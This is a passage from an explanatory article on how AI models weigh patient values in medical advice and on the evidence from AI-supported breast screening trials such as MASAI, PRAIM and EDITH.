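| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Ernie 4.5 VL (Baidu) | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% |
| Sonar Pro (Perplexity) | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| GLM 4.6 (Zhipu AI) | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
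| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

All twelve models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled doctors did. Individual doctors' weights ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, and six of the models gave autonomy less weight than any doctor did.

The percentages exaggerate the differences in behaviour, because converting weights into shares magnifies small gaps between the weights. Working backwards through the formula gives a more practical comparison. Suppose one option respects the patient's wishes but is medically worse for them, the other does the reverse, and nothing else is at stake. The fitted weights imply that the doctors would side with the patient's wishes about 56% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 22%, which is still a big difference for a patient who wants to refuse treatment.

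Chandak and colleagues also measured how far each model's overall profile was from the doctors' pooled profile. Eight models were no further away than 95% of individual doctors, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large the closest. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro were outliers, though Kimi K2 became an outlier only after five extra doctors joined the panel. By another statistical method, four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably belong with the outliers. The number of outliers therefore depends on the panel and the method, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro stayed the furthest from the doctors when other physicians relabelled the cases.

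The relabelling changed the individual models' profiles more. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. Any two physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all. The table is therefore weak evidence that Claude gives most weight to avoiding harm, or DeepSeek to justice.

The models were also much more consistent than the doctors as a group. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. In about four-fifths of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where the doctors were divided. Rewording a case rarely changed the answer, while reversing a value-laden detail, such as which treatment the patient preferred, changed it 23% of the time. The researchers treat this as evidence that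 models respond to values, though the recommendation usually stayed the same.

In their explanations, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing, so a patient may not suspect that a model would nearly always favour the same side. The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, but a patient usually consults only one model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's approach can ask another, but if a hospital chain installs a single model, thousands of patients get advice based on the same priorities.

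A model's closeness to the doctors does not prove that its values are good, just as agreement with a tumour board did not prove that treatment was good. The panel consisted of volunteers, mostly recruited through American academic hospitals, and no one on it answered as a patient. No one could ask the patient a question or propose a compromise, which is how good doctors often resolve such conflicts. OpenAI funded part of the research and its model drafted the cases, but GPT-5.2 did poorly, so there is no sign that this helped it.

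Priorities can also change from one version to the next. In July 2026 the researchers ran all 50 cases on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about double that of GPT-5.2, and its weight on justice fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. Its usual recommendation changed in six cases, and its overall profile moved just inside the doctors' range. The researchers included the only other newer models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the rewording test but have not published profiles for them. A hospital that relied on the January results would therefore know little about the model it was using after an update.

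The dilemmas come from areas such as intensive care, organ transplants and psychiatry, so it is unclear how far the results apply to cancer. A model that puts medical benefit well ahead of autonomy might recommend surgery to a woman with low-risk DCIS even though she would rather have monitoring. But it might also recommend monitoring, if it rates that as better for her. Researchers could test this with cases that differ only in the woman's wishes. Audits are starting to cover specific diseases. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare invented patients with type 1 diabetes and judge whose blood sugar was better controlled, which involves trade-offs between different risks.

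### Collecting the decisions of many groups

Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who worked on both the growth hormone paper and the audit, wants much more evidence about human values. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) starts from triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, because AI models already help with it. It proposes an international project that would need at least as much data as any existing one. The main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record the decisions of a wide range of professionals and lay people in many clinical situations, covering both what they do and what they think they should do.

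Watson shows why it matters to collect judgements from a wide range of people. One or two New York doctors could not have known that South Korean colleagues would choose S-1, or that some patients could not afford the drugs Watson recommended. The 25 doctors in the audit are better than one or two, but they can't speak for patients, nurses or people in poorer countries. A larger collection of judgements would let a hospital compare a model's judgements with those of the people the hospital serves, and could reveal disagreements that are missing from a single reference panel.

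Medical records are an unreliable guide to what people value because they also reflect who pays for treatment. Kim and colleagues describe patients with advanced rectal cancer for whom both Watson and the tumour board recommended the drug regorafenib. Some of them received older chemotherapy because regorafenib was expensive and the national insurance did not cover it. A model trained on the treatments these patients received would learn that doctors prefer the older drugs for people like them, even though the doctors had recommended regorafenib.

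Treatment records also reflect doctors' habits. Chandak and colleagues cite research which found that doctors' beliefs about proper treatment explained more of the regional variation in American health spending than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A model trained on records from a region where doctors operate readily would learn to recommend surgery readily, whatever the patients there would have wanted.

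Asking people what they should do avoids some of these problems but creates others. Doctors don't always act on the values they say they hold, and an hour-long survey about imaginary patients is a poor imitation of a clinic. Researchers could ask respondents to ignore cost, but money spent on one patient's drug is not available for another's, so ignoring cost is also a value judgement. Recording the reason alongside each decision, as Choi and colleagues did on a small scale, would be better. Developers could then distinguish "the patient could not afford it" from "the patient did not want it", and decide openly which reasons a model should learn from.

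Even a perfect collection of decisions would not settle whose decisions a model should follow. Yu and colleagues point out that a group's combined preference may not match that of any particular member, and that the interests of patients, doctors and insurers can be incompatible. If 60% of women with low-risk DCIS would choose surgery and 40% monitoring, a model that always followed the majority would wrongly recommend surgery to the 40%.

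## Should a model adapt to each patient's values?

A program could avoid imposing the majority's choice on everyone by changing its recommendation to fit each patient's stated values and goals. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall called for such software, which she named "value-flexible." She used Watson for Oncology to show what goes wrong without that flexibility. Other philosophers disputed her argument, and some later extended it to cancer screening.

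### McDougall's argument

McDougall starts from shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes values, and they choose a treatment together. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best treatment for a patient depends on what that patient cares about as well as on the medical facts. Of two people with the same terminal cancer, one may want more chemotherapy and the other palliative care.
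2. A program that ranks treatments has to rank them by something, and Watson used disease-free survival.
3. Watson applied this value to every patient, and nothing prompted doctors or patients to see it as a value. They could easily take the top of the list for the right answer.
4. The patient's own values therefore did not drive the ranking. They came in afterwards, as a reaction to it.
5. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to shape the ranking from the start. Relying on such a program therefore takes medicine back towards paternalism, with the computer in the role of the doctor who knows best.

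McDougall describes the value behind Watson's ranking as a long life. This is not quite the same as disease-free survival, since a drug can delay a relapse without helping the patient live longer. Her claim that the value was hidden also needs some qualification, because doctors could see the survival figures, though not how the ranking would change for a patient with other priorities.

The result is paternalistic if people rarely look past the top item on a ranked list, because the program has then in effect made the decision, but the patient loses little if people treat that item as one opinion among several. McDougall's argument is conceptual, and only experiments can show which is more common.

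A value-flexible program can be simple. Suppose drug A gives patients an average of 30 months without disease and a 40% chance of lasting nerve damage, while drug B gives 26 months and a 5% chance. A program that ranks the drugs only by disease-free survival will always put A first. A value-flexible program could instead ask how many disease-free months the patient would give up to avoid lasting nerve damage that was otherwise certain. If the answer is x, A scores 30 − 0.4x and B scores 26 − 0.05x, so B ranks higher for anyone whose x is above about 11 months. A violinist might well give up more than that, while a man who mainly wants to be well for his daughter's graduation might give up much less.

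Designers already used a method called value-sensitive design, but mostly to build in values that a whole community shares. McDougall wanted designs to allow for differences in values between patients.

### Is advice a decision?

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, raised three objections to McDougall's argument. One is that Watson used machine learning and was not really AI, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it was. This does little to weaken the argument, which would apply equally to a ranking printed on paper.

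Another objection is that McDougall judged a whole technology by one version of one product. Di Nucci thinks machine learning is especially good at personalising care, and better placed than overworked oncologists to take a patient's wishes into account. McDougall also wants systems that take those wishes into account, so they largely agree on this point. Someone still has to ask each patient what they want, because large amounts of data can't reveal it.

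The most important objection is that Watson only advises, supplying evidence quickly and cheaply, and the doctor and patient then decide. On this view, patients should take part in the decision but not in working out the evidence. Di Nucci adds that if ranked options put pressure on patients, doctors have always done the same. In an interview with DataEthics, Di Nucci agreed that Watson should give purely medical advice and leave out the patient's values. The article warns that including those values could make the advice opaque.

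This resembles Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. It is a good argument for a program that reports "30 months, 40% chance of nerve damage" for drug A. But it doesn't justify a program that colours drug A green for "recommended", because recommending the drug already requires weighing months against nerve damage. Watson would have had to stop before the ranking to give purely medical advice. The worry about opacity applies to a program that combines everything into one score. A program could avoid it by showing the forecasts first and the ranking separately, with a slider for x that the patient can move.

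In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that she had not predicted a catastrophe. She thought systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, moved the dispute towards something researchers can measure. Research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites that explain treatment options, measures value-congruence, which is how well people's choices match their values. A hospital could ask patients what matters to them, give a random half of its doctors access to the program's ranking, and compare the two groups. If 75% of choices matched the patients' values without the ranking and 60% matched with it, McDougall's fear would be well founded. Someone would still have to decide which treatment matches which values, and researchers would need to record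 the values beforehand, in case the ranking influenced what patients said they wanted.

Debrabander and Mertes also distinguish two ways Watson could affect a patient's autonomy. The way it presents results may affect her ability to reach her own decision, and the way it produces its knowledge may affect her ability to carry out what she wants, for example if the program has no information about the treatment that would suit her best.

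Doctors can also discuss values with patients without putting them into the software. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, offer a five-part guide for such conversations. The doctor first checks the tool, then discusses the patient's understanding of her illness and what matters most to her. Together they choose among all the suitable options, including whether to use AI at all. Macri and Roberts had not yet tried the guide in a clinic. It would suit an oncologist who has half an hour with each patient, but screening services read thousands of mammograms, usually without any such conversation.

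### Personal thresholds for breast screening

In 2022 Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski made a similar case against built-in thresholds in screening. Since patients disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer, Birch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold is right for all of them. They compare six ways of using a model:

| Pathway | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Uses the patient's values? |
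|---|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation suited to the patient | Yes |
| B | Makes a recommendation suited to the patient | Accepts or overturns it | Yes |
| C | Estimates the probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values | No |
| D | Applies a fixed threshold | Accepts or overturns the result | No |
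| E | Applies a fixed threshold | Nothing | No |
| F | Makes a recommendation suited to the patient | Nothing | Yes |

Birch and colleagues recommend research towards pathways A and B. The British studies of Google's system tested a setup closest to D, because each screening service had one threshold and human arbitrators could overrule the result.

They reject F, even though it uses the patient's values, because they expect patients to distrust it. When they surveyed American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a reader or an algorithm would hide uncertainty about their images, or deal with it without considering their preferences. A large Dutch survey found that the public did not support AI reading mammograms alone. These are reasons to keep a human reader for now, but opinions may change as people get used to the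 technology.

To learn a woman's values, a service would give her a questionnaire at or before screening, modelled on those financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. It would cover false alarms, missed cancers, overdiagnosis and the worth of extra years in good or poor health. A woman who normally hates false alarms could override her usual answers, perhaps because her sister has just been diagnosed. Women who have no preference, or don't want to give one, would get a sensible default.

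Turning a patient's answers into a threshold is the hard part. On investors' questionnaires, people mostly rate how far they agree with general statements. Two women might both strongly agree that a missed cancer is worse than needless surgery, yet one would accept 50 false alarms to find a cancer and the other 500. Their thresholds would be about 2% and 0.2%. On a useful questionnaire, patients would therefore have to give numbers or choose between clearly described outcomes.

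Most women's results would stay the same whatever they answered. In the earlier example of 10,000 women and two settings of one model, the choice of setting changed the result for only 602. If the clinic questioned only women with borderline scores, fewer women would have to answer, but the question would reveal to them that something on their mammogram looked suspicious.

### How many false alarms people accept

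The case for personal thresholds depends on how much people differ, and they differ greatly. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies to inform Canada's screening guideline. One was an American survey from 2000 of how many false alarms 479 women would accept for each life saved over ten years. About 80% would accept 100, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

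Other researchers use choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary tests or programmes. Their choices show how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another. In a French experiment with 810 women, women would accept an average of about 48 false alarms leading to a biopsy for each breast cancer death prevented. But 92% would accept 10 and only 48% would accept 30, so a minority with very high limits raised the average. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports 205 false positives per life saved and contrasts this with the French figure of 48. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the French figure counts only false alarms that ended in a biopsy.

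Some women find false alarms much more distressing than others do, which may explain some of this variation. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had had a false alarm. Seven called it the worst thing that had ever happened to them, but most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% would attend screening again. Eighteen months after screening, 29% reported anxiety about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammograms had been clear.

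People disagree just as much about overdiagnosis. *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening* (Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,000 British adults on how many overdiagnoses per 1,000 people screened they would accept in return for a given benefit. The sample matched the population by age and sex, according to the men's health organisation Healthy Male. Depending on the cancer and the benefit, between 3.5% and 7.4% would accept no overdiagnosis, according to MDedge. Between 7.1% and 13.9% would accept all 1,000 people being overdiagnosed to prevent one or five deaths. Only 29% had heard of overdiagnosis before.

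Patients' values also differ from those of the people who treat them. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues ran a choice experiment on CT colonography, a scan that looks for bowel cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. They analysed answers from 72 patients at a London hospital and 50 professionals, including surgeons, radiologists and nurses. Everyone compared a standard scan with an imaginary one that found more disease but led to more healthy people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera.

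| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false alarms accepted per extra cancer found (median) | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Extra false alarms accepted per extra polyp found (median) | 22 | 6 |
| Accepted every number of false alarms offered for a cancer | 27 of 72 | 3 of 50 |

The patients' figure is hard to take literally. Participants learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 times, so 4,250 unnecessary ones would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Someone who accepted that rate should skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. If 5,000 people did so, and colonoscopy missed nothing, doctors would find 1.5 more cancers than with the standard scan and do about 4,740 more unnecessary colonoscopies. That is 3,160 for each extra cancer, which is below the 4,250 they accepted. Many patients probably meant only that finding cancer matters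 far more to them than avoiding a false alarm. But 4,250 was also the highest number on offer, so some might have gone higher.

Boone and colleagues ask whose weights should count when researchers evaluate a test. Professionals understand the consequences better, but patients undergo the tests and society pays for them. Yet the professionals' answers imply accepting two or three perforations for each extra cancer detected, so expertise doesn't guarantee a moderate view.

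Surveys also use different units, which matters when turning an answer into a threshold. Boone and colleagues cite the American figure of 500 as false alarms per extra cancer found, but the women were asked about lives saved. If one in five of the extra cancers found meant a life saved, 500 false alarms per life would equal 100 per cancer, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Using 500 directly would give 0.2%, and the model would recall many more women than the women surveyed had agreed to.

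### Unstable answers, missing answers and shared appointments

People's answers can change with the wording of the question. Pillay and colleagues describe telephone interviews with 106 women about screening. 78% said they would definitely attend after hearing how far it reduced deaths from breast cancer, but this fell to 53% when they heard that it would not increase their chance of living longer. In the bowel study, 16 of the 47 participants who had first accepted any number of false alarms changed their minds after a reminder of the harms. In a survey of 803 Dutch and Australian women, at least half said they would always attend screening, even if it overdiagnosed six women for each death it prevented. Only a third could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

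Birch and colleagues expect some of these problems and want researchers to test the questionnaire carefully and explain the concepts to patients. A fixed threshold is no safer, because the developers who choose it are open to the same influences, but an unstable answer is still not a good basis for deciding whether a woman needs a biopsy. A cautious service could ask each question in two ways and depart from the default only when both answers point in the same direction. It could also offer only three or four settings, since few people can say whether they would accept 80 false alarms or 90.

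Some women are unsure how to weigh the benefits and harms of screening. Pillay and colleagues describe an American study in which researchers asked women attending for mammograms whether earlier detection was worth some extra false alarms. About 11% of white women, 24% of Hispanic women and 27% of Black women were unsure. More information doesn't always help. In a small study of women in their 40s, the share who were unsure whether to have screening rose from 6% to 20% after they watched a video about its benefits and harms.

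Software could estimate missing answers from those of similar people, but the surveys suggest that the estimates would often be wrong. In the British survey, Van den Bruel and colleagues found that people aged 50 or over accepted less overdiagnosis than younger people, while in the bowel study the patients who accepted any number of false alarms tended to be older. Using a default would be more honest, but everyone who doesn't answer would then get the same fixed threshold. If Black and Hispanic women are less likely to state a preference, they will be more likely to get a threshold based on somebody else's values.

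Birch and colleagues do not discuss the limited number of appointments, which seems the most serious difficulty for a public screening programme. Suppose the service in the earlier example can see only the 446 women per 10,000 that setting A recalls. If a quarter of women ask for setting B, the service recalls about 150 more, one or two of whom have cancer. If the clinic sees women in order of arrival, about 150 of the nearly 600 recalled must wait, including about 12 with cancer. If it sees the women at highest risk first, most of those who wait will be women who asked for the lower threshold, so their choice gains them little.

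More staff would solve this, but they would need funding. A service could also let women choose a higher recall threshold than the default, since this frees appointments and any woman can already decline a recall. It could offer a lower threshold only when it had spare capacity. This would be workable, but it would accommodate women who fear overtreatment and refuse many who fear a missed cancer. The main recall threshold in a shared programme will therefore have to remain a collective decision. The case for adapting to personal values is stronger in treatment, where the patient bears most of the consequences and there is usually time to talk.

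### Do language models change their advice?

A language model may already be value-flexible, because patients and doctors can tell it their values in ordinary words. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, February 2026) tested this with cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software extracted 22 short cases from 98,759 notes, and Basu used two. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

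Four models received each case 13 times, once with no stated preferences and once with each of 12 statements from the patient. The statements covered both sides of six issues: quality or length of life, risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted. On risk, for example, the patient would either "prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller" or take bigger risks for a better outcome. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its recommendation from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

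| Model | Rating with no stated preferences | Average change after a statement | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |

The models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, but their ratings usually moved by a point or less. Basu concludes that a model may say it has considered a patient's wishes when its advice has barely changed. In one passage Basu puts the changes at 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but that calculation seems to divide by the length of the scale twice. By the study's own index, the changes were 13% to 27%.

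Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret, because nobody established how far the ratings ought to move. A patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need urgent tests, in which case good advice would hardly change. Basu predicted that a patient who wants the safest option should get less aggressive advice, but for chest discomfort the safest option may be more tests. The scale also limits how far some models' ratings can fall, since a rating that starts at 2 can drop by only one point.

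The models' statements that they considered a patient's preferences are also weak evidence, because the instructions told every model to do so and the answer form asked whether it had. The models rated their own advice, and no clinician checked whether a change in rating from 3 to 2 meant different treatment. The study used two cases and ran each combination once, so the ranking of the four models could easily change in a larger study.

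Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. Without them, the rating moved in the predicted direction for four of the eight statements. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria raised this to five, and so did asking it to state its default leanings first. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change. None of the differences was statistically significant. In another version, Basu used a second request to have the model criticise its own advice but did not feed the criticism back, so the criticism could not have improved the recommendation.

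Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians who will judge the advice without knowing which model wrote it. The panel could also decide in advance how much each statement should change the advice. Basu could then tell a model that fails to adjust its advice when it should from one that correctly leaves it unchanged.

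## What to measure before a cancer model is adopted

Even a good result in Basu's planned study would not show whether patients do better with a model's advice. Screening software poses the same problem. A service that wants to adopt it must choose which results to wait for, and those that matter most to patients take the longest to arrive.

### From stored images to deaths

Researchers can test a screening model at five levels, and each takes longer than the one before:

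1. Accuracy on stored images. They run the model on old mammograms and compare its output with later diagnoses, as Kelly and colleagues did.
2. Effect on readers. Radiologists read the same images with and without the model. In one such test, described in *ESR Essentials*, sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%.
3. Cancers found in use, along with the number of women recalled.
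4. Interval cancers and advanced cancers.
5. Deaths from the disease.

Researchers have to measure harms alongside these. They can count false alarms within weeks, but estimating overdiagnosis takes many years.

A model that does well at one level of testing often does not do well at the next. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%. The paper also reviews a mammography experiment in which readers became much less accurate when the software's suggestions were wrong.

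Many clinics bought an older generation of breast screening software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a large study of this software in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, though this could have been chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and its use in screening could not be justified.

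How much evidence a service needs before adopting a model depends on how bad each mistake would be, as Rudner argued about drugs and belt buckles. A service that adopts a model based only on tests with stored images takes a large risk that it will perform poorly in the clinic. If the service waits for data on deaths, women may go ten years or more without a tool that would have helped them. Software that only adds a third opinion can cause extra recalls but is unlikely to make two human readers miss a cancer, so it needs less proof than software that clears mammograms nobody else will look at.

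### Earlier treatment without longer survival

Earlier detection helps patients only if earlier treatment works better, and sometimes it doesn't. MRC OV05/EORTC 55955, a trial that Gordon Rustin and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2010, tested the blood marker CA125 in women whose ovarian cancer was in remission. The marker often rises months before a relapse causes symptoms. The women had a blood test every three months, and neither they nor their doctors saw the results. When a woman's CA125 passed twice the normal limit, the researchers randomly assigned her either to learn the result and start chemotherapy as soon as possible, or to carry on without knowing until she had symptoms or other signs of relapse.

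Of the 529 women assigned this way, those in the early group started chemotherapy about five months sooner. Their median survival was 25.7 months, against 27.1 months in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The early group's quality of life declined sooner.

A study that counted survival from the start of chemotherapy could have reported a success. The early group would have seemed to live about three months longer, but only because the count began sooner. Likewise, a model could accurately predict relapse from scans and help doctors act earlier, yet add months of treatment without helping patients.

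The trial tested early detection of relapse, in women whom doctors could rarely cure by then, so it doesn't show that early detection is useless in general. The result might also differ with today's drugs and operations. In older randomised trials, mammography reduced deaths from breast cancer. But those trials compared screening with no screening, and nobody has shown that finding the additional cancers AI detects has the same benefit.

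Fewer advanced cancers do not prove benefit either. In the main British trial of ovarian cancer screening, with more than 200,000 women, the group screened with a blood test had about 10% fewer advanced cancers than the unscreened group, but not significantly fewer deaths from the disease.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, has reached the fourth level. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people.

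In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious spots. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

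Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,020 women they could analyse:

| | AI-supported reading | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Screen readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Women recalled | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) |
| False alarms | 617 (1.5%) | 614 (1.5%) |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| In situ cancers | 60 (25%) | 38 (19%) |
| Invasive cancers up to 20 mm | 152 | 129 |
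| Other invasive cancers | 32 | 36 |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 41 more detected cancers, with only three more false alarms. In terms of net benefit, that is an excellent result if the extra cancers were worth finding. Twenty-two of the 41 were in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers came entirely from small ones.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the method was safe, which they defined as finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, although the programme normally found 5. A system that missed a third of the usual cancers could have passed. The method found 6.1 per 1,000, so the low threshold made no difference here, but it reflected a judgement about how large a loss would justify stopping the trial.

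The second report, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, covered the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Of these, 68 and 45 were in situ, so in situ cancers made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers, a smaller share than in the first report. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous.

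The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), gives the main result. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (82 cases), and the group without AI had 1.76 (93 cases). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

News coverage often described this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show only that AI was not much worse, and they decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because AI reduces the reading workload so much. At the control group's rate, that is up to about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. Another team might have set the limit at 10%, and AI would then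 have failed the test on the same data.

### Real benefit or more overdiagnosis?

Many specialists read these results as a clear benefit. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it thinks suggests real benefit and not overdiagnosis. The interval cancers also looked less threatening in the AI group, where 38 were larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the frequency of interval cancers a central measure of how effective a screening test is.

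The panel's inference is weak because "small, invasive and confined to the breast" describes both a dangerous tumour caught in time and one that would never have grown. Sánchez points out that none of the three reports measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues themselves wrote that the increase in in situ cancers could be a concern. The higher sensitivity doesn't help settle this, because every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection.

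The radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so must include some that would have turned up at the next screening or later, where finding them early may or may not have helped, and some that would never have caused any trouble. Nobody can tell which women had which kind, so researchers have to compare the groups.

The best test would be to follow both groups through later screening rounds. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the control group should gradually catch up as its missed tumours grow. A gap in diagnoses that never closed would be an estimate of overdiagnosis. But the test works only if the control group is still screened without AI, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started introducing it. Once similar software is used on the control group's mammograms, it will find harmless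 tumours there too, and the gap would close even if overdiagnosis were common.

Chance could also make overdiagnosis hard to detect. Suppose 20 of the 65 cancers were overdiagnosed. By the end of the next round, each group might have had about 700 cancers in total, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 40 between them, twice the number overdiagnosed. Pooling several trials would help, and so would reporting the grade of every in situ cancer, since low-grade ones are the most likely to be harmless.

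MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most mammograms without a large rise in missed cancers, but much weaker evidence that the extra detections save lives. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praises the results but notes other limitations. The trial tested one AI system with one make of scanner in one country, had no data on ethnicity and did not assess cost-effectiveness.

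### What other screening studies count as success

The German study PRAIM, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is several times larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists if they had passed a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

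In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of that extra 1.0 per 1,000, a rise of 68%. Invasive cancers rose by about 8%, which could have been due to chance. Invasive cancers of the least aggressive grade rose by 30%, while those of the most aggressive grade fell by 29%. This pattern fits the worry about overdiagnosis better than MASAI's results do.

PRAIM's results are also easier to doubt, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, and they tended to use it on easier cases. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After adjustment, it had fewer (37.4 against 38.3). The conclusion about recalls therefore depends on the adjustment, which may well be right.

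Denmark's results look better on false positives. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Letting software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reader is riskier. In a 2026 study, this cut reading workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 15%, more than the researchers had been prepared to accept.

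In Britain, the GEMINI study kept both human readers and used AI as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that senior readers reviewed every case that the AI flagged but the first two readers had cleared. They were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. The design is meant only to find more cancers and saves no reading time.

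Britain's much larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), began recruiting in November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites should take part, starting in Cambridgeshire. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram, as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores each mammogram first, and one or two people then read it, depending on the score. The researchers randomise whole clinic days, and each centre uses one AI product, also chosen at random.

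| Study | How women came to have AI | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | At random | At most 20% more interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose | Detection and recalls no worse than without AI |
| GEMINI | All women, after two human readers | More cancers found |
| EDITH | At random, by clinic day | At least 1 more cancer and at most 2 more recalls per 1,000 women |

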